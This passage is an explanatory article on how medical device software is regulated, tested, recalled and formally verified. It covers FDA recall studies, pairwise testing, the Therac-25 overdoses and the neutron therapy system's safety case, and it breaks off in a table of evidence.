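# What medical device software failures teach about verifying learned components in safety-critical AI

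## How medical device software is checked, approved and recalled

Medical device software is software that controls a medical device or is itself sold as one, such as a program that reads scans. It has run hospital machines for more than forty years. In the United States, makers must report many of its failures to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and publishes much of what it receives. Engineers have also tried to prove mathematically that some of this software is correct. Newer devices often contain learned components, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The record of older software therefore offers evidence about which failures proof can prevent, a question that matters for AI generally.

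A typical device is the infusion pump, which pushes a drug or fluid into a patient at a rate that a nurse enters. Software reads the keypad, drives the pumping mechanism and raises the alarms. The FDA estimates that a modern pump's software may have more than 100,000 lines of code.

### From hazard list to release

Before writing a pump's software, the maker lists the ways the pump could hurt someone. It might deliver too much, deliver nothing, push air into a vein or fail to sound an alarm. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires the maker to draw up this list, estimate how likely and severe each harm is, add controls until the risk is acceptable, and check that the controls work. The FDA and university researchers have published a sample hazard analysis for a pump that delivers pain-relieving drugs.

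Many of the controls then become software requirements, for example that the pump must stop and sound an alarm when air enters the line. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. IEC 62304 is the standard for turning the specification into software, and it covers every stage from planning to maintenance.

IEC 62304 first asks the maker to put the software in a safety class. The starting point, as Greenlight Guru's *IEC 62304 software safety classes* explains, is the ISO 14971 risk analysis. For this purpose the maker assumes that the software will fail, and counts only those protections that lie outside it, such as a separate hardware cut-off. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation, summarises the result:

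- Class A: the remaining risk is acceptable.
- Class B: the remaining risk is unacceptable, but the possible harm is not serious.
- Class C: the remaining risk is unacceptable, and the possible harm is serious injury or death.

A pump that could deliver a fatal dose of morphine is in class C unless something other than its software would prevent that dose. The institute calls these definitions problematic because makers generally may not sell devices with unacceptable risks. The definitions make more sense as a rating of the software before counting its own safeguards.

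The class determines how demanding the later steps are. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on artificial organs, describes these steps in order. Engineers test each unit of code against acceptance criteria they define themselves. They then combine the units and check that they work together, often by deliberately causing faults, before running the whole program on the real hardware. At release, the maker records every known defect still in the software and the reason for leaving it there. Each later change needs its own risk assessment and new tests. All of this evidence comes from running the software and observing the results, so it covers only the situations the engineers thought to create.

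These checks are verification, which establishes whether a product meets its specification, while validation establishes whether it meets its users' needs in practice. An alarm that sounds at the specified volume passes verification, but it fails validation if the nurse at the far end of the ward cannot hear it. Of the two, IEC 62304 covers only verification. Its 2015 amendment, which Europe adopted as CENELEC's *Medical device software* (2015), excludes validation and final release of the device from its scope, even when the device consists entirely of software.

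Neither ISO 14971 nor IEC 62304 requires mathematical proof. The manufacturer chooses the methods, and usually chooses testing. The FDA has focused its oversight on the development process and on tests of the whole system. It acknowledges that a good process gives only indirect evidence about the resulting software, and that comprehensive system testing is "beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest of systems".

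The current version of IEC 62304 is the 2006 edition with the 2015 amendment. A second edition has been in preparation for years. The first committee draft, in 2025, drew just under 1,500 comments. In July 2026, the Johner Institute expected a second draft within weeks, a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a large change in which Level I would replace class A, and Level II would replace both class B and class C.

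### Clearance, use and recall

Before selling the pump in the United States, the maker needs the FDA's permission. Pumps usually get it through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That older device may itself have faults. Devices that pose the highest risk generally need premarket approval, a more demanding review of evidence on safety and effectiveness. Even that review misses many problems. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports on research in the medical journal *JAMA*, which found that more than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade later had serious recalls. Those recalls were not limited to software.

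The word "recall" suggests a truck collecting faulty pumps, but often nothing leaves the hospital. The FDA, in *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, defines a recall as a firm's correction or removal of a marketed product that violates the laws the agency administers. A correction can be a repair or an adjustment on the spot, and for software it is often an update. Makers start almost all recalls themselves. When a correction or removal is meant to reduce a risk to health, the firm must report it to the FDA within 10 working days. The FDA then ranks the danger:

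- Class I: a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.
- Class II: possible temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm.
- Class III: harm is unlikely.

(The FDA also sorts devices themselves into Classes I to III, and there the order runs the other way, with Class III the riskiest.)

Recalls record what firms decided to fix, while reports of individual incidents go into a separate database, Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE). Makers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. Makers must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. The FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that the reports cannot be used to establish how often a problem occurs or what caused it. Some events are never reported,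 and for those that are, nobody may have checked whether the device was at fault.

The database's labels also make software faults hard to find. Among reports from late April to late August 2026, openFDA, the agency's public data service, lists 11,850 with the label "Computer Software Problem" and 28,872 with the label "Pumping Stopped". A pump that stops because of a programming error could easily carry only the second label. Some reports also combine many events. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a *BMJ* study which found that errors in these summary reports had hidden nearly 12,000 adverse events. In March 2026 the FDA announced that AEMS, a single system for all the products it regulates, would replace MAUDE that May. A new interface will not correct the old reports. Recall notices have their own limits, but they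 usually explain better what went wrong inside a device.

### Three kinds of proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive search to show that a program, or a model of it, satisfies a written specification in every case the specification covers. Work on medical devices mainly uses static analysis, model checking and theorem proving.

Static analysis examines source code without running it. Suppose a pump calculates its flow rate by dividing a volume by a duration. A tester might try durations of 60, 90 and 1 minutes, while a static analyser computes the range of values the duration could hold when the program reaches the division. If an earlier line rejects every entry below 1, the range excludes zero, and the analyser has proved that the program never divides by zero there. If no such line exists, the analyser flags the division. It may also flag safe divisions, because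 the ranges it computes can be wider than the real ones. A clean result is a proof only if the analyser is "sound", meaning that it accounts for every state the program could reach. Some tools are not sound, because they only look for patterns that often indicate a bug.

Model checking works on a simplified description of the design, which lists the states the pump can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. A program then explores every path through this model. Engineers might use it to check that no sequence of events silences the alarm while air remains in the line. If some sequence does, such as pausing the pump, swapping the battery and resuming, the tool lists the steps. Large designs are hard to check because each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, and thirty such variables allow more than a billion.

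Theorem proving uses a logical argument instead of a search. To prove that the stored dose always equals the keyed dose, an engineer shows that the two are equal when the pump switches on, and that no keypress can make them differ if they were equal before it. They are therefore equal after any number of keypresses, for every possible dose. Software checks each step of the reasoning. The method depends on finding the right argument, whereas model checking mostly takes computer time.

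Mashkoor and Biro (2015), in *Towards the Trustworthy Development of Active Medical Devices*, used theorem proving and model checking on a design for a haemodialysis machine, which filters the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. One requirement was that the software must disconnect the filter from the dialysate, the fluid that carries the waste away, within 60 seconds and sound an alarm if the dialysate's temperature rises above 41°C. They rewrote this requirement as logical statements about the state of the machine, and proved that every event in their model keeps those statements true.

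They reported correcting more errors while writing and reviewing the model than while proving things about it, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having to be precise. The model checker often failed on the more detailed versions of the design because they had too many states. A tool then translated the finished model into C, but nobody had proved that the translation preserved the safety properties. The requirement also changed slightly, from "within 60 seconds" in English to "less than 60" in the logic. This change is harmless because the logic is slightly stricter, but a proof that starts from the logic could not have revealed it.

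Mashkoor and Biro note that formal methods are "highly recommended" for the most critical software. That phrase comes from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, not from IEC 62304. Malhotra and colleagues have since worked out where proof would fit into the IEC 62304 process. The table summarizes their scheme.

| Step in IEC 62304 | Usual evidence | What formal methods would add | What the result depends on |
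|---|---|---|---|
| Units (clause 5.5) | Tests on chosen inputs | Static analysis and proof on the source code | The written contract for each unit |
| Integration (5.6) | Interface checks, deliberate faults | Model checking of the design | The match between model and code |
| System (5.7) | Tests on the real hardware | Checks of timing and control against a model of pump and patient | Assumptions about pump and patient |
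| Release (5.8) | List of known defects | List of properties still unproven | Someone having thought of the property |
| Change (6.2) | Risk assessment, repeat tests | New proofs where the change broke old ones | Model, properties and code staying in step |

Employees of Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, co-wrote the paper, so its claims of benefit need reading with that in mind. The paper says early on that the method covers every scenario, "leaving nothing to chance". It later concedes that a proof holds only for the specified properties, under the recorded assumptions, and only as far as any model matches the code.

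Those conditions apply to every proof about a device. A pump's specification may omit air bubbles. The model of its surroundings may assume that the pressure sensor always reads correctly. A programmer may have patched the shipped code after the engineers finished the model. In each case the proof remains valid, but the patient is still in danger.

Malhotra and colleagues answer that proof at least makes the remaining uncertainty explicit, because whatever is unproven can be named and recorded in the safety file. This is a fair point about assumptions and about the match between model and code, but it is much weaker for properties nobody thought to state, since nobody can record those either.

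### How a learned component differs

A learned component can give wrong answers even when its code is correct. For example, the code for a neural network that detects bleeding in brain scans does little more than multiply and add, using a very large set of numbers fixed by training. A static analyser might show that the arithmetic never overflows, and a reviewer might find no mistakes in the code, but the network could still miss a bleed.

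*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers mostly from the aviation, rail and car industries, traces such mistakes to the learning process. The type of model the designers chose may be unable to represent the true relation between scan and diagnosis. The training data are only a sample of the cases the model will be used on. The training procedure may produce a worse model than the data would have allowed. These errors add to the ordinary bugs that any software can have.

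The specification is a harder problem. "The stored dose equals the keyed dose" is easy to write down, but nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels amount to a bleed. If somebody could, a programmer could code the rule directly, and there would be little reason to train a network. Delseny and colleagues count "specifiability" among the main obstacles to certifying such systems. Engineers can still state and prove narrower properties, such as that an output never exceeds a fixed limit. For the rest, they rely on a test set of cases with answers supplied by experts. This again tests only a sample, and the result may not hold if the hospital's patients or scanners differ from those in the sample, a problem known as dataset shift.

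Retraining can change a device's behaviour without changing its code. The FDA can now approve some of these changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Agreed methods for testing AI-enabled devices are still being developed. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft international standard IEC 63450 as *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and the draft was open for public comment until 24 September 2026.

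## What the FDA recall records from 1983 to 2011 show about software faults

Two studies have sorted the FDA's recall records by cause, one for 1983 to 1997 and the other for 2006 to 2011. Few devices contained learned components in those years. The records give a rough idea of how many failures in conventional software could have been prevented by formal proof, and how many by better testing alone.

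### What went wrong in 342 devices

In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (2001), Wallace and Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined 383 recalls that manufacturers started because of software problems between 1983 and 1997. Radiology machines accounted for 30% of these recalls, heart devices for 21% and laboratory diagnostics for 19%. Software problems accounted for 165 of the 2,792 device recalls (6%) in fiscal years 1983 to 1991.

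Each FDA record held a short description of the problem and another of its cause. From these, Wallace and Kuhn identified the type of fault in 342 cases, which they sorted into 13 classes. The largest class, at 43%, was logic faults, in which the software handled a condition or combination of conditions wrongly. One patient monitor, for example, failed to sound a necessary alarm when a second cartridge in its other slot had detected a false signal. Calculation faults made up 24%. They included mistyped constants, rounding errors and overflows, in which a number grows too large for the space allotted to it. Another 6% were "change impact" faults, in which makers broke one thing while changing another. Some upgrades brought back a defect from at least two versions earlier.

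Logic faults made up a fairly steady share of the total. *Software Quality Lessons from Medical Device Failure Data* (Wallace and Kuhn, 1999), a fuller report on the same data, put that share between 30% and 60% in every year from 1985 except 1995. But the yearly numbers were small, with only 11 logic faults in 1996 and 15 in 1997.

None of the failures in the sample killed or seriously injured anyone, so the sample excludes disasters such as the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses in the 1980s. Some of the faults might have done serious harm if the devices had stayed in service, but the records did not contain enough information for Wallace and Kuhn to estimate this. Their percentages describe software faults that makers caught in time, and the deadliest faults may have a different mix of causes.

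### How many conditions trigger a failure

Wallace and Kuhn also examined what test conditions would have exposed each fault. Only 109 of the 342 reports had enough detail to determine this. Some of these faults needed a single condition. On one device, users could set the upper carbon dioxide alarm above its limit without any warning, and one test with too high a value would have revealed this. Others needed two conditions at once. For example, a ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its total flow was below 2.2 litres per minute.

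Three of the 109 faults needed more than two conditions to occur. The most complicated, in a drug pump, needed four: the patient had received a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's clock, and the battery was charged.

The other 106 faults, or 97%, would have shown up if the makers had tried every pair of settings. This is called pairwise testing, and it takes far fewer tests than trying every combination. A device with three on/off switches has eight possible combinations, but four tests cover every pair of settings: one with all three switches off, and one for each of the three ways to have exactly two on. For any two switches, those four tests include off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on.

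The saving grows quickly with the size of the device. Wallace and Kuhn's example has 20 inputs with 10 settings each, which gives 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take more than 3,000 years. The number of pairs is much smaller:

- There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ways to choose two inputs.
- Each choice has 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of settings.
- That makes 190 × 100 = 19,000 pairs of settings.

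Every test gives a value to all 20 inputs, so it covers 190 of the 19,000 pairs, and at least 100 tests are needed to cover them all. Some overlap between tests is hard to avoid, but Wallace and Kuhn cite a method that covers every pair in 180 tests. They thought most makers of the devices they studied could afford that many.

A few hundred well-chosen tests would have been enough to find many of the software faults that led to these recalls. Formal verification might have found them too, but it was not necessary.

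This conclusion is limited because a tester has to put the right inputs on the list. One device showed the wrong kind of warning when used with old electrodes. A single condition triggered this fault, but a tester would find it only after thinking to vary electrode age. The tester must also choose values that reveal faults, such as a flow below 2.2 litres per minute, and know what the device should do in each case.

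The 109 reports may also be unrepresentative. Many of the other 233 gave the cause only as "software error". Faults that are easy to trigger are probably easier to diagnose and describe, so the vague reports could contain a larger share of the faults that are hard to trigger. Other hard-to-trigger faults may never have led to a recall. A fault that needs five unusual conditions could remain undetected for a pump's whole working life, or stop the pump once in a way that nobody can reproduce.

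NIST no longer considers pairs sufficient and now recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, reports that later work in other fields found failures involving up to six factors. It also reports that several studies found as many faults with such tests as with exhaustive testing, though it offers no guarantee. In the 20-input example, any four inputs have 10,000 combinations of settings, so covering them takes at least 10,000 tests. Covering every combination of six takes at least a million. Makers would have to automate such tests, including the check on each result, and model checking starts to look less demanding by comparison.

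### Requirements faults inside the logic class

Wallace and Kuhn put only 4% of the faults in their requirements class, which covers wrong or incomplete specifications. The true share was probably higher, because recall records often describe only what a device did. If a monitor misbehaves when two events happen together, the specification may have omitted that combination, the designer may have handled it badly, or the programmer may have made a mistake. The monitor's behavior is the same in all three cases. Wallace and Kuhn therefore classed most such faults as logic faults, though they acknowledge that the faults could have come from the requirements, the design or the code.

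Whether formal verification would have caught a fault depends on what the specification required. One device in the logic class switched itself to "off" when power returned after an interruption, giving its operator false information. If the specification required the device to always start in the off state, the code met it and a proof would have confirmed that. If the specification required the device to resume what it was doing, an attempted proof would have failed and exposed the fault. The published description fits both possibilities.

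Wallace and Kuhn add that calculation faults and omissions can also begin in the requirements. If every logic, calculation and omission fault had begun there, the share of faults originating in the requirements would be 74% instead of 4%. 74% is too high, since a mistyped constant, for example, is plainly a coding error. But the records don't show where the true share lies between 4% and 74%, so nobody can use this study to work out what fraction of the faults a proof of the code would have caught.

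### Which methods could have reached the faults

For each of the 13 classes, the table lists methods that might have found its faults. The examples and the checks in the third column are shortened from Wallace and Kuhn. The last column is a judgement, because Wallace and Kuhn do not match static analysis, model checking or proof to each class. They recommend formal methods only for components that interact wrongly and, in general terms, for some requirements and for complex systems. They also suggest formal or informal proof that an algorithm is correct.

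| Fault class and share | Example | Ordinary test or check | Formal method that could reach it (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 43% | Second cartridge blocks an alarm | Tests of limits, abnormal conditions and combined parts | Model checking, if the specification covers the situation |
| Calculation, 24% | Overflow, rounding error, wrong constant | Unit test | Static analysis for overflow; proof for the formula |
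| Change impact, 6% | Upgrade restores an old defect | Repeat of earlier tests | Proof, if the maker repeats it after each change |
| Data, 5% | Invalid input stops the system | Test with invalid data | Static analysis |
| Requirements, 4% | Specification leaves out an exceptional condition | Review, system test | None for a missing requirement; model checking for a contradiction |
| Timing, 3% | Two processes fall out of step | Timing analysis, integration test | Model checking with time included; none for an inaccurate clock |
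| Omission, 3% | Product lacks a required function | System test | Proof, if the function is in the specification |
| Quality assurance, 3% | Nobody tested a modified version | Review of the project | None |
| Other, 3% | Typing error in an algorithm | Unit test, code reading | Proof for some, none for others |
| Initialization, 2% | Program fails to store starting values for its next run | Repeated runs | Static analysis or model checking |
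| Interface, 2% | Software does not work properly with another device | Integration test | Model checking, if the model of the other device is accurate |
| Fault tolerance, 1% | Wrong action after a power supply fault | Stress test, abnormal conditions | Model checking, if the model includes the fault |
| Configuration management, 1% | Engineer revises the wrong master copy | Version control, repeat of earlier tests | None |

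Logic and calculation faults make up two-thirds of the total, and either testing or formal methods might have caught most of them. The better choice would have depended on cost and on how rare the triggering conditions were. The drug pump that failed after 31 days is a good candidate for model checking. A tester could easily overlook the passing of a month, or decide not to wait that long, whereas a model checker can step through the days in an instant, provided someone has included the calendar in the model.

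The quality assurance faults were cases in which the maker had not run a test or had not validated a change before releasing it. A more powerful technique would not have solved this problem, because a company that skips its tests after a change might just as easily fail to redo a proof.

### Software's share of later recalls

By the time of the second study, software caused a larger share of recalls. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices*, started with 13,413 FDA records from 2006 to 2011. Many gave the same reason because one faulty part had been used in several models, and removing these duplicates left 5,294 recalls. The researchers searched these for 461 words that suggested a computer fault, such as "battery" or "reboot", and read the 4,200 matches by hand. Another search, for words such as "upgrade", found 94 recalls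 that the first had missed.

The final count was 1,210 computer-related recalls, a category that included faults in batteries, circuits and sensors as well as software. Software caused 778 of these, or 14.7% of all device recalls, compared with Wallace and Kuhn's 6% for 1983 to 1991. The FDA got a similar figure with a different method, using the cause that its own staff assign to each recall. Its *Medical Device Recall Report* (2014) lists 746 recalls with a software cause in fiscal years 2008 to 2012, or 15.1% of the total.

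Software was less dominant among the most dangerous recalls:

| Cause | Computer-related recalls | Of which Class I | Devices affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 778 | 14 | 2.3 million (19.2%) |
| Hardware | 179 | 8 | 4.2 million (35.2%) |
| Battery and power | 70 | 8 | 2.4 million (19.8%) |
| Sensors, displays, speakers and connections | 41 | 2 | 0.3 million (2.3%) |
| Other or unclear | 142 | 10 | 2.8 million (23.5%) |
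| Total | 1,210 | 42 | 12.0 million |

Software caused 64% of the computer-related recalls but only a third of those in Class I. Fewer than 2% of software recalls were in Class I, compared with 11% of battery recalls. Infusion pumps show a similar pattern. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (2019) attributes 45 direct causes of such recalls to hardware failures and 17 to software failures.

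The average software recall covered about 3,000 devices, compared with about 23,600 for the average hardware recall. This may be partly because software recalls often involve large, expensive machines. Among the recalls that Alemzadeh and colleagues judged critical to safety, 13 recalls of radiotherapy accelerators covered 4,415 machines, while 15 recalls of infusion pumps covered 945,300. But a single accelerator treats many patients, so the number of devices understates how many people a fault could affect.

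Software and hardware faults are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Alemzadeh and colleagues included battery failures because a well-designed device should detect a failing battery and protect the patient. They also describe an X-ray table that could start moving because of a short circuit. Disconnecting the power did not stop it, because a backup battery took over. A formal model that included the short circuit might have revealed that the operator had no way to stop the X-ray table. They concluded that many recalled devices lacked a needed safety mechanism or had one that did not work properly, and they recommended formal modelling for rare situations that are hard to test.

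Makers dealt with 623 of the 778 software recalls, or 80%, by issuing a new version or a patch. In another 130 they only notified customers or told them how to work around the problem. A software update is much cheaper than replacing a pump, but it also changes a working device, and changes caused at least 6% of the faults in Wallace and Kuhn's sample.

### What recall data leave out

Most of what the FDA knows about a fault comes from the device's manufacturer. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, covers 3,934 recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers had identified the problem in 96% of them. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers also do most of the analysis of causes, and the FDA checks whether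 their reasoning makes sense. A company that finds a bug has little reason to also report that its specification was poor or that it had skipped a test.

The FDA then reduces the explanation to a single label. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (2023) found 27 labels in its sample. Their meanings often overlapped, and some did not seem to fit the maker's account. One brain implant recall was labeled "process control", which refers to manufacturing, but the maker said the reason was that the device might fracture during implantation. Both could be true, but a reader cannot tell how they are connected. Wallace and Kuhn had the same problem decades earlier when they tried to fit loosely worded descriptions into published fault categories.

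In a newer count, Chen and colleagues found that 3,715 of 43,100 recalls of devices with 510(k) clearance, or 9%, had one of six software labels. They counted AI-enabled devices separately. The 9% is not comparable with the earlier 15%. The 43,100 are probably records of individual products, several of which can belong to one recall. A quarter of them also carry the label "other" or "under investigation by firm", and some of those may be software faults, so the count depends heavily on the labels.

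Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The yearly number of device recalls rose by 97% between fiscal years 2003 and 2012, and the FDA attributes most of the rise to better reporting. Radiology recalls rose from just over 100 a year to about 250 after the agency held public meetings on radiation safety in 2010 and the press covered the subject. Some firms told the FDA they had become more vigilant. Excluding radiology and the companies that inspectors had cited for poor reporting, the overall increase was 27%. The growth in software recalls may also be due partly to closer attention and partly to the growing number of devices that contain software.

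Recall records omit devices with software that were in use and never failed, so the records alone cannot give a failure rate. GAO counts more than 190,000 distinct medical devices under FDA oversight, but that total includes devices without software, such as surgical masks. Without a count of the devices with software in use, we cannot tell whether software became more or less reliable between the two studies.

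The records also omit how the maker had checked the software. Wallace and Kuhn could not tell whether the companies in their sample had used the practices recommended in their paper, and left open why those practices had failed if the companies did use them. A recalled pump may have gone through thousands of tests or very few, with or without static analysis. The recall databases therefore cannot show whether formally verified devices fail less often than others. That evidence has to come from individual devices whose developers published what they proved.

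## Formal methods in hospital machines: radiotherapy and X-ray systems

Recall notices rarely describe the code behind a fault. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), is much better documented because Leveson and Turner reconstructed its failures from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. AECL had relied on testing, mostly of the complete machine. Engineers applied formal methods to two later machines, a neutron therapy system in Seattle and an X-ray system from Philips, and published their findings.

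### Two bugs in the Therac-25

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a target to produce X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of their intensity. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. The turntable also had an aiming position, with a mirror and a light, in which the beam should have stayed off.

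On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for electrons. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e", pressed return through the remaining fields and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one requested, so she pressed "P" to proceed and it fired again. The prescribed dose was 180 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation), but later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He died five months after the overdose. On 11 April the same correction on the same machine led to a second fatal overdose.

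The program ran several tasks at once, which communicated through shared variables. Leveson and Turner reconstruct the fault from AECL's own description:

1. Once the operator had entered the mode, one task read it and began setting up the beam for X-rays. Setting the magnets that bend the beam took about 8 seconds.
2. The task should have watched for edits during all of that time. But it cleared the flag that made it watch too early, after the first of several short delays.
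3. The cursor reached the bottom of the screen, which set a variable marking data entry as complete. During a later delay, the operator went back up and changed the mode to electrons. The screen showed the change.
4. Another task read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The beam settings stayed as they were for X-rays, and no part of the program compared them with the turntable.

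This is a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on the order in which tasks happen to run. Slow typists never triggered it. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, had to practise before he could type fast enough to reproduce it at will, and AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them typing speed mattered.

The overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause, an overflow in a one-byte variable. While the machine waited for a treatment to begin, the program ran a setup routine several hundred times. Each pass added 1 to the variable, and the program checked the turntable's position only if the result was not zero. One byte can hold only 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 gave 0. Leveson and Turner explain that the program therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press "set" during such a pass, with the mirror still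 in the beam's path. The patient should have received 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. AECL corrected the fault by storing a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of adding 1.

### What a model checker could have found

A model checker would have been well suited to finding the race condition, because it tries every order in which tasks can run. The engineers would have needed to specify a property such as "the beam never turns on at X-ray strength unless the target and filter are in place". This property was not hard to think of, since a turntable in the wrong position is the basic hazard of any machine with two modes. If the model had included the keyboard, magnet and turntable tasks and allowed edits at any time, the checker should have produced a sequence very like the five steps above.

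Checking a model of the software would have caught the editing bug only if the model was detailed enough. A model based on the intended design might have shown the program watching for edits until the magnets were ready, and it would have passed. A model could also miss the counter bug if it represented the counter as an ordinary whole number, which would never return to zero as it grew. A static analyser run on the code itself would have flagged the addition as a possible overflow. For both bugs, the details that mattered were in the code, so a proof about the design could have missed them.

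Ordinary tests were unlikely to catch the fault behind the Tyler accidents. Testing every pair of settings would have exposed most of the faults that Wallace and Kuhn could analyse in the recall records, but the settings there were routine and only the timing was unusual. Ed Miller, an FDA official whom Leveson and Turner quote, wrote that these machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without an accident.

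Investigators traced only three of the six overdoses, two in Tyler and one in Yakima in 1987, to specific bugs. Miller thought the counter had probably caused one in Hamilton, Ontario, as well. Nobody could say which error caused the other two, in Georgia and in Yakima in 1985. Model checking might have prevented those too, but nobody can test that claim without an identified fault.

### What lay outside the code

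AECL's previous machine, the Therac-20, also had the data-entry bug. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use the machine edited prescriptions in odd ways and blew its fuses up to three times a week. Nobody was hurt, because separate protective circuits kept the beam off. AECL left many such circuits and mechanical interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the whole system and that reusing well-tried software does not guarantee it.

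AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that testing had reduced them. Including them might have revealed how much depended on the program. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10<sup>-11</sup>, without explaining where the number came from.

The operators also saw misleading dose readings. The chambers that measured the dose read too low under so concentrated a beam, so the display in Tyler showed 6 units delivered out of 202. Pressing "P" was a natural response. One clinic saw about 40 low-dose-rate warnings on some days, and operators had learned to treat them as harmless. A proof that assumed accurate dose readings would not have covered this situation.

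AECL then had several chances to stop the accidents. After the first overdose, in June 1985, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers said it could not. After the accident in Hamilton that July, AECL blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It replaced the design and claimed this improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". A consultant to the Hamilton clinic and the Canadian regulator each wanted an independent sensor on the turntable, but AECL did not install one at the time. In February 1986, AECL told the hospital in Yakima that the Therac-25 could not have caused a patient's burns there, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. It told the hospital in Tyler much the same after the first accident there, and the hospital returned the machine to service four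 days before the second.

After Hager showed how to trigger the bug, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape its contacts open. The FDA found the letter inadequate because it described neither the defect nor the danger. AECL also began planning changes to the hardware and software, but nine months later it had not installed them. One of its managers said the changes would have prevented the last Yakima overdose. In February 1987 the FDA asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine treatment, and it later rated the recall Class I. AECL agreed to add an interlock on the turntable and a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

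AECL then had a consultant examine the most dangerous parts of the code. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, the consultant found no faulty path through the functions that spread the beam and select its energy. But those functions were so complex, and time so short, that the inspection gave little confidence in them. AECL therefore added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. It was right to protect patients by other means when it could not verify the code.

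The Therac-25 case may make formal methods look more useful than they usually are. Leveson and Turner note that few computer-related accidents involved coding errors and that most came from requirements that omitted or mishandled some situation. A proof that code meets its requirements does not catch errors in the requirements themselves.

### One safety claim in many parts

The Clinical Neutron Therapy System at the University of Washington treats tumours that resist conventional radiotherapy. By 2016 it had run for more than 30 years without a serious treatment error due to the machine or its controls. Its engineers write the control software themselves and have long been interested in formal methods. An earlier version followed a 2,100-line specification in Z, a mathematical notation. Jacky explains in *Formal Safety Analysis of the Control Program for a Radiation Therapy Machine* that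 the amount of detail was part of the difficulty, since the written requirements and the program each filled hundreds of pages.

The engineers later rewrote the software in EPICS, a language for controlling scientific instruments. *Investigating safety of a radiotherapy machine using system models with pluggable checkers* (Pernsteiner, Loncaric and colleagues, 2016) describes an effort to verify one property of the whole machine. During treatment, the beam must turn off if any physical setting moves outside the tolerances in the prescription, unless the operator has overridden the check. Operators can override it because a faulty sensor can raise a false alarm.

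Several components have to work together to stop the beam. Suppose the treatment couch rotates too far. An embedded computer reads the angle and sends it over a network to the therapy control software, which compares it with the prescription. The software then signals a programmable logic controller (PLC), a type of industrial computer, which opens a relay. The relay cuts the power that accelerates the particles, and the beam stops.

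Pernsteiner and colleagues described this chain in Alloy, a modelling language whose analysis tool searches for counterexamples. The argument has the form *S* ⇒ *P*, where *P* is the safety property and *S* combines the claims about the components. A counterexample is a sequence of events in which every claim in *S* holds but the beam stays on when it should not. In an early version, the tool found one in which the network lost a message. No one had stated that the network must deliver every message, so the team added this claim to *S*.

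They also made sure that the model allowed normal treatments. If two claims in *S* contradict each other, no sequence of events can satisfy both, so the tool finds no counterexample and *S* ⇒ *P* holds regardless of how the machine behaves.

Each claim in *S* needed its own evidence, and the strength of that evidence varied:

| Component | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy control software | It signals for shut-off whenever a reading is out of tolerance | Automated proof for every state and input |
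| The same software | Every internal reference points to something that exists | Static check |
| Connection from software to PLC | The shut-off signal goes to the correct relay inside the PLC | Static check of the program and its startup script |
| PLC | Only the therapy software changes that relay, and opening it always triggers shut-off | Static analysis of the PLC's logic |
| Embedded computers, network, hardwired relays, moving parts | Each behaves as described | Signed statement from an expert who has inspected it or its documents |

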